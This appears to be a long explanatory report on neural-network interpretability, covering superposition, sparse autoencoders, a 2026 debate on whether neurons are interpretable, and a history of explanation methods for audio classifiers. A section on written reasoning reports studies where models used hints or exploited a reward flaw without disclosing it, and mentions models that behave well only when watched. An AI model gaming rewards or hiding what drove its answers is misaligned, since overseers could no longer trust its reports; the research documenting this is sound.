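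Neither patch alone restores the output. Patching h2 overshoots, and patching h1 makes the output worse, so a researcher who patched only h1 might conclude that it works against the right answer, when in fact the two units produce that answer together. The patched states are also artificial, since no input to this network can produce h1 = 2 with h2 = 0. Patching does give causal evidence, but about a network in a state that combines activations from two separate runs.

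### Three features in two dimensions

Circuits are easier to understand if each neuron represents one thing, but many neurons seemed to represent several. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes the older view that this neuron had acquired two unrelated features, since cats and cars shared no underlying feature as far as anyone could tell.

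Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, sets out two hypotheses about how networks represent meaningful concepts, or features. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in the space of their activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

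Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (−½, √3/2), v3 = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores the features as h = x1·v1 + x2·v2 + x3·v3, where x1, x2 and x3 measure how strongly each feature is present and v1, v2 and v3 are the features' directions. To read feature i back, it takes the dot product of h with v_i (multiply matching coordinates and add) and applies ReLU. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −½.

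| Features present | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the interference. When two are present, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1, and when all three are present, they cancel out completely. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with very little error. If each is present in half of all inputs, two or more coincide half the time. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks started to use such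 arrangements once the features became rare enough.

The two stored numbers are the activations of two neurons. The first is 1 for feature 1 and −½ for features 2 and 3, so a person who looked at that neuron alone would see it respond to all three features. This mixed response does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives several other possible causes. In the simplest case, a network may store two features in two neurons along the diagonals, instead of giving each feature its own neuron. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though two neurons have room for both and the features don't interfere with each other.

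### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

If features are directions and few are present at a time, a second network might be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a model's activations x and rewrites them as a much longer list f, most of which should be zero:

f = ReLU(W_e·(x − b_d) + b_e)
x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the biases b_e and b_d to minimise

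(sum of squared differences between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The squared differences push the SAE to reproduce the activations, and the term with λ pushes it to use few features. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so people or another language model have to name them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one.

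In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and extracted thousands of features. A member of the team rated samples of neurons and features for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it, while features typically scored about 12. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature was active on text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers fixed it at a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

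Confidence in SAEs then fell. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Barez and colleagues list further failures, such as features that never become active, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering its output, SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. *Methodological disaster zone* connects this result with a wider complaint that advanced interpretability methods often fail to beat simple data analysis. The usual summary scores are also too easy to satisfy, because an SAE can score well even on a network with random weights, a problem similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues found with some saliency maps. Still,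 some of the features found in trained models clearly reflect something learned.

An SAE finds features in one place and does not show how the model gets from one feature to the next. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which are meant to show these steps. They use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate how a block of neurons transforms its input, not just the activations it contains. The researchers replace the model's blocks of neurons with transcoders, fix the attention weights at the values they had on one prompt, and then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. With attention fixed, these contributions can be added together. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into the graph as "error" nodes, which have no interpretation.

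For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph linked features for "Dallas" to features for "Texas", and those to "Austin". The team then replaced the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" ones, and the output changed to "Sacramento". This experiment is stronger evidence than the graph, which describes a replacement for the model and could be wrong about the original. The researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

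### Cammarata's challenge

Researchers developed SAEs and transcoders because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake, and that he was partly responsible for it. He had helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

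He went back to the neuron for cats and cars and concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. These extra cases make the interpretation persuasive, since someone who thought only of cats and cars would not have predicted them. According to a 30 October revision of the essay, the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

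Cammarata also withdraws the main example of superposition in that network, a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. If the network had stored the car feature there, later neurons should read the combination back out, but none does. He attributes the messy upper layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret.

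He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the finished neuron would think these patterns were arbitrary.

He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, and the two sides can mean different things. He calls the audit preliminary and says the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing".

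Much of the dispute is about that last condition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the standard for a single meaning too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. An ingenious reader can find a common theme in almost any set of texts, so researchers need to test the theme by using it to predict new cases, as with the pool table.

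In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, points out that this figure is not directly comparable with the later 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. The 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL, and when Cammarata used current AI tools to re-examine a random sample of 500 of that model's 307,200 neurons, he judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Because the model had not changed, the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard. With a sample of this size, chance could shift the 70% by only about four points, but the sample cannot show how much of the increase comes from the different standard.

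Two other critics doubt the result matters as much as its admirers think. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

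Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because a label for a neuron is a small part of an explanation. In the switch network, h1 counts the switches that are on and h2 detects when both are on. These labels are correct and cover every hidden neuron, but they aren't enough to work out the network's output, which also depends on the weights 1 and −2 in the last line. A large language model has far more such connections than neurons. Nanda makes a similar point in Hindustan Times with an imagined neuron for pointed objects, which is harmless by itself and becomes part of a dangerous plan only when it is active together with another neuron.

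### What the later experiments add

Potts's charge that this was a hunch has less force since November 2026, when *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) appeared as the essay's technical companion. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90% estimate. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons.

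The team set the weakest 92.2% of those blocks' activations to zero on each pass through the model, and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So most of what a neuron contributes comes from its strongest activations, which are also the ones that people find easiest to describe. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could

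- tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy;
- predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough that putting the predictions in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage;
- write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because the passages are easy to tell apart from random text. Even the vague description "sport" would pick out most of the passages for a neuron that responds only to basketball. Repairing damage is a harder test because a vague description gives the wrong activation strength at the wrong tokens. Tigges and colleagues conclude that most neurons have a single role or one role that far outweighs the rest, but that some are polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role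 related to tornadoes.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether the sparsity holds for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) kept the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs for a token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in all four families of models that are not mixtures of experts. "Sparse" is accurate as a proportion, but a person cannot read an explanation that involves 286,000 neurons for every token. Søgaard's point about size therefore still applies, even if the neurons are clean. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% estimate.

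Other work also suggests that neurons deserve more attention than they got when researchers focused on SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons. It also found a case where the transcoder helped. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no neuron dedicated to "red". Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do isolate the colour.

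*Neurons Speak in Ranges* disagrees more directly, reporting that even the neurons most strongly tied to a concept are consistently polysemantic, and that different concepts tend to activate a neuron to different degrees, with little overlap. If that is right, part of the disagreement arises because studies of the strongest activations find fewer of a neuron's meanings.

Searches for groups of neurons suggest more modest progress. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found thousands of groups in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding beforehand what to look for, including groups for grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. It tested each group for necessity (the behaviour fails without it) and sufficiency (the group can support the behaviour when others are removed). Groups of at most 128 neurons passed both tests in at least one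 layer on 10.3% of new prompts. On the rest, the method found no group that small, which may mean that none exists or that the method missed it.

### Reasoning written out in words

Language models can also explain themselves in words, and many now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is usually plausible, but researchers have to test whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Attribution graphs gave an early reason to doubt that it is. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

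Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, without looking inside the model. They ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and they can check whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

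In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault without artificial hints. They asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and counted the pairs where a model consistently gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in only 0.04%. The same Claude model did poorly on the hint test, which measures something different. A model that contradicts itself has a bias that its arguments don't disclose, while a model that follows a hint without mentioning it may still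 give consistent answers.

A model's written reasoning also tends to leave out less when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, changed the hints so that using them took several steps of calculation, and the models nearly always wrote those steps out. So if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, its reasoning is fairly good evidence of how it reached the answer. On easier tasks, if the reasoning doesn't mention a cue, that is very weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

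### What the methods can establish

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and give a guarded answer. They warn against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network, which is all a probe can show. They treat causal tests of necessity and sufficiency as central, and describe uses that depend on them, such as editing what a model knows, steering its output and monitoring its activations. Each of these can succeed on a specific behaviour without anyone understanding the rest of the model.

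They say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for failures that ordinary testing handles badly, such as a model that behaves well only while people are watching. The risks they list include false confidence from a partial or wrong explanation. They treat the study of mechanisms as one of several approaches, to be combined with behavioural testing, and consider it an open problem to determine when understanding the mechanism is necessary.

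## Why audio models received less attention

Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders all began with photographs or text. Deep neural networks also process sound, for example to transcribe speech or to detect when a factory machine is running abnormally. In *Focal Modulation Networks for Interpretable Sound Classification*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2024) wrote that researchers had explored interpretation extensively for vision and language, but that audio had received "limited attention", mostly in the form of post hoc explanations.

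In January, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, still called explainable AI for audio considerably less developed and far less thoroughly tested than explainable AI for images and language. In October, Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, also placed audio behind vision. Such remarks come from the opening pages of papers, where researchers have a reason to present their subject as neglected, and they rest on citations of other papers instead of counts.

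### Counting the gap

Some literature reviews provide counts, though none set out to measure this gap. In *Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning*, Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2023) found 29 papers on interpretable models that recognise emotions and similar states from sound or images. Twenty used only images or video, one used only audio, and eight combined several kinds of data. The 20-to-1 ratio probably overstates the difference, because the search terms included "facial expression" and excluded music.

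*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people judged explanations of medical AI. Images appeared in 27 of the studies, text in four, and audio in one. Text was rare even though language is not generally considered a neglected area of interpretability research. The counts mostly reflect the kinds of data that hospitals use.

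A survey can also show neglect of audio by giving it no category. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) organises the field around three "principal data types": tables, images and text.

This evidence supports the claim that fewer papers were about audio. It doesn't show that audio models received less attention per model, because none of the reviews includes a count of the models there were to explain. If researchers had built 20 emotion recognisers for faces for every one they built for voices, one audio paper among 21 would be proportionate.

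### How a sound becomes a picture

Several of the proposed causes concern the spectrogram, a picture of sound that shows the energy at each frequency over time. Most audio classifiers in this literature take a spectrogram as input.

A digital recording is a long list of measurements of air pressure. The five-second clips that Della Libera and colleagues used contain 16,000 measurements per second, or 80,000 in all. To make a spectrogram, a program cuts the list into short overlapping slices. Theirs last 23 milliseconds, and a new one starts every 11 milliseconds. For each slice, the program then calculates how strongly the sound vibrates at each of several hundred frequencies. Buck and colleagues write the calculation, called a short-time Fourier transform, as

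X[m, k] = sum over n of x[n] × w[n − mH] × e^(−2πi·kn/N)
S[m, k] = |X[m, k]|

Here x[n] is the n-th measurement, m is the index of the slice and k is the index of the frequency. The window w picks out one slice, H is the number of measurements from the start of one slice to the start of the next, and N determines how finely the program divides the frequencies. The exponential stands for a pure tone, and the sum is large if the slice contains that tone.

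Each X[m, k] is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow. Its length gives the strength of the tone, and its angle, called the phase, gives the point the tone had reached in its cycle. The spectrogram S keeps the length and discards the phase. It shows time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis, and the settings of Della Libera and colleagues produce a grid of 513 by 431 cells. Many other systems use a mel spectrogram, which merges the frequencies into bands that are wider at higher frequencies, roughly in line with human hearing.

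Because these spectrograms lack phase, the separate spectrograms of two sounds aren't enough to predict the spectrogram of their mixture. Suppose each sound contributes a tone of strength 1 to the same cell. In the mixture, that cell contains 2 if the tones are in step, about 1.41 if they are a quarter of a cycle apart, and 0 if they are half a cycle apart and cancel. The separate spectrograms are the same in all three cases. Phase is also needed to turn a highlighted part of a spectrogram back into sound, so a program has to copy it from the original recording or estimate it.

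### Pictures that few people can read

Audio researchers often blame the spectrogram. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, call it too technical for lay users and even for experts outside engineering. Johnson and colleagues think that attribution maps are easier to interpret over photographs, because spectrograms require expert knowledge. Cuccovillo, Papastergiopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Open Challenges in Synthetic Speech Detection*, add that attribution maps over spectrograms are ambiguous and leave much to the viewer's judgement, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to help courts recognise faked voices. Anyone can see that a network used a face when the map highlights one in a photograph, but most people don't know what a highlighted patch around 3,000 hertz, 1.2 seconds into a recording, represents.

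The evidence for this cause is mainly expert opinion. The nearest experiment is Zhang and Lim's own, in which 175 people tried to recognise emotions in short voice clips, with or without explanations from a model. Highlighting the important moments did not improve their answers. Their answers improved when they could hear the same actor say the same words with other emotions and the model also described differences such as pitch and loudness. The highlights were a coloured bar along the clip, not a map over a spectrogram, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can read spectrograms. If anything, it suggests a wider problem, since the highlights did not help even when nobody had to read frequencies. In earlier interviews, one participant thought the bar showed the speaker's tone rising and falling.

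However, unreadable pictures only partly explain the lag. Audio engineers regularly work with spectrograms, and Buck and colleagues consider visual explanations suitable for machine monitoring because its users are technical. The difficulty of reading the pictures would limit public access to explanations more than it would stop researchers from developing them.

Listening also takes time. A person can view nine pictures almost at a glance, but nine five-second clips take 45 seconds to play. ESC-50, the set of 2,000 environmental recordings that Della Libera and colleagues used, takes 2 hours and 47 minutes to play once. This plausibly slowed research that depends on people inspecting many examples, but it was probably a minor cause, since reading takes time too and that did not hold back work on language models. Zhang and Lim also found no significant difference in the time people took with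 and without explanations, though their clips lasted only about three seconds.

### One cell, several sounds

In a photograph, an object in front usually hides whatever is behind it, so most small regions show one thing. But sounds add together, so if two people talk at once, many cells of the spectrogram contain energy from both voices. An attribution map that highlights such a cell does not show which voice the network used. Della Libera and colleagues illustrate their method with a mixture of church bells and dripping water, where the map picks out the bells. These two sounds are easy to separate because the bells dominate one half of the frequency range and the water the other.

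A single sound also occupies many separate cells of a spectrogram. A sung note at 200 hertz normally also has energy at 400, 600 and 800 hertz, with gaps between them. LIME hides patches of neighbouring pixels, which suits a dog in a photograph but cuts a note into pieces. A 2020 method called audioLIME separates a recording into its sources and hides those instead, presumably to avoid this problem. Overlapping sounds may have slowed the field, but this is an inference.

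The two axes cause a related problem. A dog in a photograph remains a dog if it moves left or up. In a spectrogram, moving a sound to the right only makes it later, but moving it up changes what it is. If the first three frequencies of that note move up by 100 hertz, they become 300, 500 and 700 hertz, whereas a real note at 300 hertz would have 600 and 900 above it. The shifted sound no longer has the regular structure of a sung note. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, mention this difference between the axes as a reason to study vision methods separately on audio. They don't show that it discouraged anyone from studying audio models, and networks designed for images can classify spectrograms quite well despite it.

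### What happens when part of a sound is missing

LIME, SHAP and occlusion tests all hide part of the input. They can't simply delete part of a spectrogram, because the network needs a number in every cell, so they have to replace it with other values. García-Peguinho and colleagues published a study of these replacements, which they call fills, in September 2026.

Researchers took 1,100 clips from AudioSet, a large public collection of labelled sounds, with 50 from each of 22 classes such as bagpipes, rain and whispering. They ran the clips through three classifiers, a transformer called AST and two versions of a convolutional network called PANNs. The PANNs versions differed only in that one was trained with SpecAugment, which replaces strips of the spectrogram with zeros. AST was also trained with SpecAugment. The researchers filled the removed parts of the spectrogram with zeros, the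 average strength of each frequency over the clip, or random noise.

The first test hid the whole clip. If a fill carried no information, no class should stand out. This table gives the most common top answer for each combination and the classifier's mean confidence in it.

| Fill | AST | PANNs with SpecAugment | PANNs without SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence (0.61) | Music (0.19) | Silence (0.33) |
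| Average strength | Mains hum (0.69) | Sine wave (0.51) | Buzzer (0.22) |
| Random noise | White noise (0.47) | Static (0.23) | White noise (0.34) |

Most of these answers are sensible, since a steady average does sound like a hum and "silence" is correct for silence. This is a problem for an explanation method, because a classifier that detects a hum in place of the bagpipes is responding to the hum as well as to the missing bagpipes.

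The second test hid parts of each clip in 9,600 different ways. Each classifier gives a score to all 527 AudioSet classes, so its output is a point in a space of 527 dimensions. Let v_hidden be the output for the fully hidden clip, v_full the output for the original and v the output for a partly hidden one. Then

d = v_full − v_hidden
Δ = v − v_hidden
τ = (Δ · d) / |d|²
off-axis distance = |Δ − τd|

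The value τ measures how far along the output is on the straight line from the hidden clip (τ = 0) to the original (τ = 1). The off-axis distance measures how far the output is from that line.

Suppose the scores for "bagpipes" and "hum" are (0, 0) when the whole clip is hidden, (4, 0) for the original and (2, 2) when half the clip is hidden. Then τ is 8/16, or 0.5. The scores for the half-hidden clip are √8, or about 2.83, away from those for the fully hidden clip, and the off-axis distance is 2, which is 71% of that. LIME uses only the bagpipes score, which has risen exactly halfway, so its result would not reflect the rise in the hum score.

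In the real experiment, the off-axis distance averaged 41 to 53% of the total for AST and 67 to 77% for the two versions of PANNs. These are ratios of lengths, so they don't mean that up to 77% of an explanation is wrong. In the example, the movement along the line is also 71% of the total.

A good classifier should also stray in some cases. If a clip contains a dog barking in the rain and a mask hides the dog, the dog score should fall while the rain score stays high, which takes the output off the line with any fill. García-Peguinho and colleagues attribute the straying largely to the fill, partly because the main direction of the straying often stayed similar however much of the clip they hid. But that direction accounted for only 13 to 32% of the variation. The comparison between the two versions of PANNs is better evidence. With zeros as the fill, the version trained with blanked strips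 strayed much less when most of the clip was hidden, while the versions differed little with the other two fills. So unfamiliarity with the fill causes some of the straying, though we can't tell from the study how much.

The study also did not include images. Occlusion tests have a similar weakness on photographs, yet researchers still published many attribution methods for images. The study therefore documents a real difficulty for audio explanations, but it does not show that this difficulty is worse than the one for images or that it caused the lag. It does give a reason to check other work. In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (March 2026), Chen, Huang and Lee replaced recordings with silence and described it as a neutral baseline that contains no information about the sound. That may be true for the language models they studied, but it was not true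 for these classifiers.

### Later data and borrowed methods

Zhang and Lim give two causes, the availability of image data and the intuitiveness of vision. The dates fit the first cause. Image researchers had ImageNet by 2013, whereas AudioSet appeared in 2017, PANNs in 2020 and AST in 2021, by which time Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients were in use. But this explanation fits general sound classification better than speech recognition. TIMIT, a shared collection of recorded speech, dates from 1993, so a lack of shared data can't explain why speech recognisers received less attention.

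The best-documented cause is that audio researchers could borrow networks and explanation methods from computer vision. Della Libera and colleagues, for example, used a network first trained on ImageNet photographs, which took separate red, green and blue channels as input. They shrank each spectrogram to 224 by 224 cells and used three identical copies as the channels. Cuccovillo and colleagues observe that much of audio AI builds on computer vision in this way, so the explanation methods for images carry over too. Buck and colleagues say these methods are popular in their own field, the detection of abnormal machine sounds, because spectrograms were already the usual input and the methods were mature and easy to add.

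Borrowing methods from image models probably reduced the incentive to design methods for sound, though this is an inference. Anyone with a convolutional audio network could apply Grad-CAM to it, so "less attention" here means a lack of methods suited to sound and of tests of whether the borrowed ones were faithful. Buck and colleagues write that most audio studies simply inspect the maps by eye.

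Audio researchers were not the only ones who rarely evaluated explanations of their models. Johnson and colleagues reviewed 29 papers, most of them about faces. Only four involved users in judging the explanations, and only one measured the explanations' validity without users.

### Early work on audio

Bob Sturm published a behavioural test for shortcuts in music systems in 2014, five years before Lapuschkin and colleagues compared image classifiers to the horse Clever Hans, so simple neglect doesn't fit the history very well. Sturm's paper, *A simple method to determine if a music information retrieval system is a "horse"*, refers to the same animal. His method alters recordings in ways that should be irrelevant, such as slightly changing the balance of frequencies while keeping the genre obvious to a listener, and checks whether the system's answers change. He applied it to leading music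 systems with excellent scores and concluded that they were succeeding without using musical knowledge.

García-Peguinho and colleagues credit Sturm with first noticing the problem in audio classifiers. They cite a 2024 survey of music genre recognition, which Sturm co-wrote, as confirming that it was still unresolved. Not all the music researchers who followed him acted on his observation, which suggests that the problem persisted more because existing ideas were not taken up than because there were too few of them.

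Researchers also applied other methods to audio early. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon adapted LIME to music in 2017, a year after LIME was published. That same year, Belinkov and Glass used probes to find out which layers of a speech recogniser represented the sounds of speech. In 2018, researchers introduced AudioMNIST, a dataset of spoken digits, and applied layer-wise relevance propagation to audio models. In 2026, Chen and colleagues described the inner workings of models that handle only speech or audio as well documented.

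### The gap in late 2026

Newer techniques took longer to reach audio models. In February 2026, *AudioSAE* applied sparse autoencoders to models of speech, music and environmental sound. In March, Chen and colleagues applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to audio-language models.

| Method | Images or text | A use on audio |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2016 | 2017, music |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 2015 | 2018, spoken digits |
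| Causal tracing | 2022 | 2026, audio-language models |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | 2026, speech, music and other sounds |

These delays of one to four years are upper limits, since someone may have used a method on audio earlier. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026), which identifies attention heads that specialise in audio, cites a 2025 study of the mechanisms inside speech recognisers.

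Researchers disagreed during 2026 about how new this work was. In February, *AR&D* (2026) called audio models underexplored and described its pipeline as the first of its kind for interpreting audio-language models. In April, *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) listed audio-language models among those already explored, and treated models that combine sound with video as the new area. More studies followed, including *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) in June, on audio-language models' bias towards text, and *Selective Listening* (2026) in October, on controlling how much sound influences them.

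By the end of the year, researchers had tried most of the main techniques on audio, and the remaining gap was in testing and scale. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), a systematic review by Ebraheem and colleagues, found too little validation and too little design specific to audio, though a single reviewer selected the studies. Das and Hitzler looked for meanings in a 32-neuron layer of a small network that received 57 ready-made measurements of each clip instead of the sound itself. A month later, Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in a language model with 35 billion parameters.

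## How audio models are interpreted

The simplest way to explain an audio classifier is to treat its input spectrogram as an image and overlay an attribution map. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) did this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output score back to its inputs. The paper's dataset, AudioMNIST, contains recordings of 60 people each saying every English digit 50 times. One network identified the digit and another the speaker's gender, each with about 96% accuracy.

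The two networks' maps for the same recording of a woman saying "zero" highlighted different areas. The gender map highlighted mainly low frequencies, which suggested that the gender network was using the pitch of the voice and the overtones just above it. The digit map was harder to interpret because its highlighted areas did not clearly match any speech sounds.

To test the idea about gender, Becker and colleagues rescaled the frequency axis of the spectrograms so that men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network usually named the wrong gender. This test is better evidence than the map, but it does not isolate pitch, because rescaling also shifts the resonances of the throat and mouth, which differ between men and women too. A company that uses such a classifier could run the same test and should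 then look for errors on women with low voices and men with high ones.

Becker and colleagues also trained networks on raw recordings, each a list of 8,000 measurements. Setting the 1% of measurements that LRP ranked most relevant to zero lowered digit-recognition accuracy from 92.5% to 77%, while zeroing a random 1% lowered it only to 92%. Zeroing the loudest 1% lowered it to 85%, so loudness may explain a good part of LRP's result.

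### Explanations that people can hear

An audio model's output can be explained with a sound that the user can play. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, produced such explanations by adapting LIME to hide instruments instead of patches of the spectrogram. Their method, audioLIME, uses a separate program to split a recording into tracks, for example bass, drums, guitar and piano, and then applies LIME's procedure to all 16 combinations of the four tracks. The track with the largest weight is the explanation. An earlier version that cut the spectrogram into about 300 patches had to sample 50,000 combinations.

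Haunschmid and colleagues then trained a classifier to rely on a shortcut. Its task was to tell guitar music from piano music, but in the training pieces drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. It scored 99.9% on new pieces with the same pattern and 12.6% on pieces where the drums accompanied the piano. When it labeled these piano pieces as guitar music, audioLIME ranked the drums as the most important track more than 99% of the time.

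AudioLIME works well when a model's shortcut coincides with an instrument. Haunschmid and colleagues also mention a successful genre classifier that benefited from sound below 20 hertz, which people cannot hear. Separating the instruments would not isolate that cue, and nobody would notice it by listening to the explanation. A music recommendation service could use audioLIME to check for planted drums. To check for inaudible sound, it would need a spectrogram or a filter that removes the lowest frequencies.

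Most recordings outside music do not divide into known instruments. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, therefore learn the parts from the data by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram X as the product of two tables without negative numbers:

X ≈ W × H

Each column of W is a pattern of frequencies, and the matching row of H gives the strength of that pattern at each moment. Suppose W contains a hum with strengths of 2, 1 and 0 at low, middle and high frequencies, and an alarm with strengths of 0, 1 and 3. If the hum lasts throughout and the alarm sounds only at the second of three moments, the product is

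| Frequency | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At moment 2, the middle frequency contains both sounds, and the method assigns half of the energy there to each. (This is an approximation, because it ignores phase.)

For ESC-50, a dataset of environmental recordings, the system learned 100 patterns and then kept them fixed. A second network, the interpreter, uses the classifier's activations to estimate the strength of each pattern over time. It is trained so that the patterns, combined at these strengths, rebuild the spectrogram, and so that a weighted sum of the strengths reproduces the classifier's output. The patterns that contribute most to this sum form the explanation, and the system converts them back into sound using the phase of the original recording.

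The interpreter's top answer matched the classifier's for only 65.7% of clips. For the remaining third, the explanation comes from a model whose top answer differs from that of the classifier it is supposed to explain. A user can at least compare the two answers and discard the explanation if they differ.

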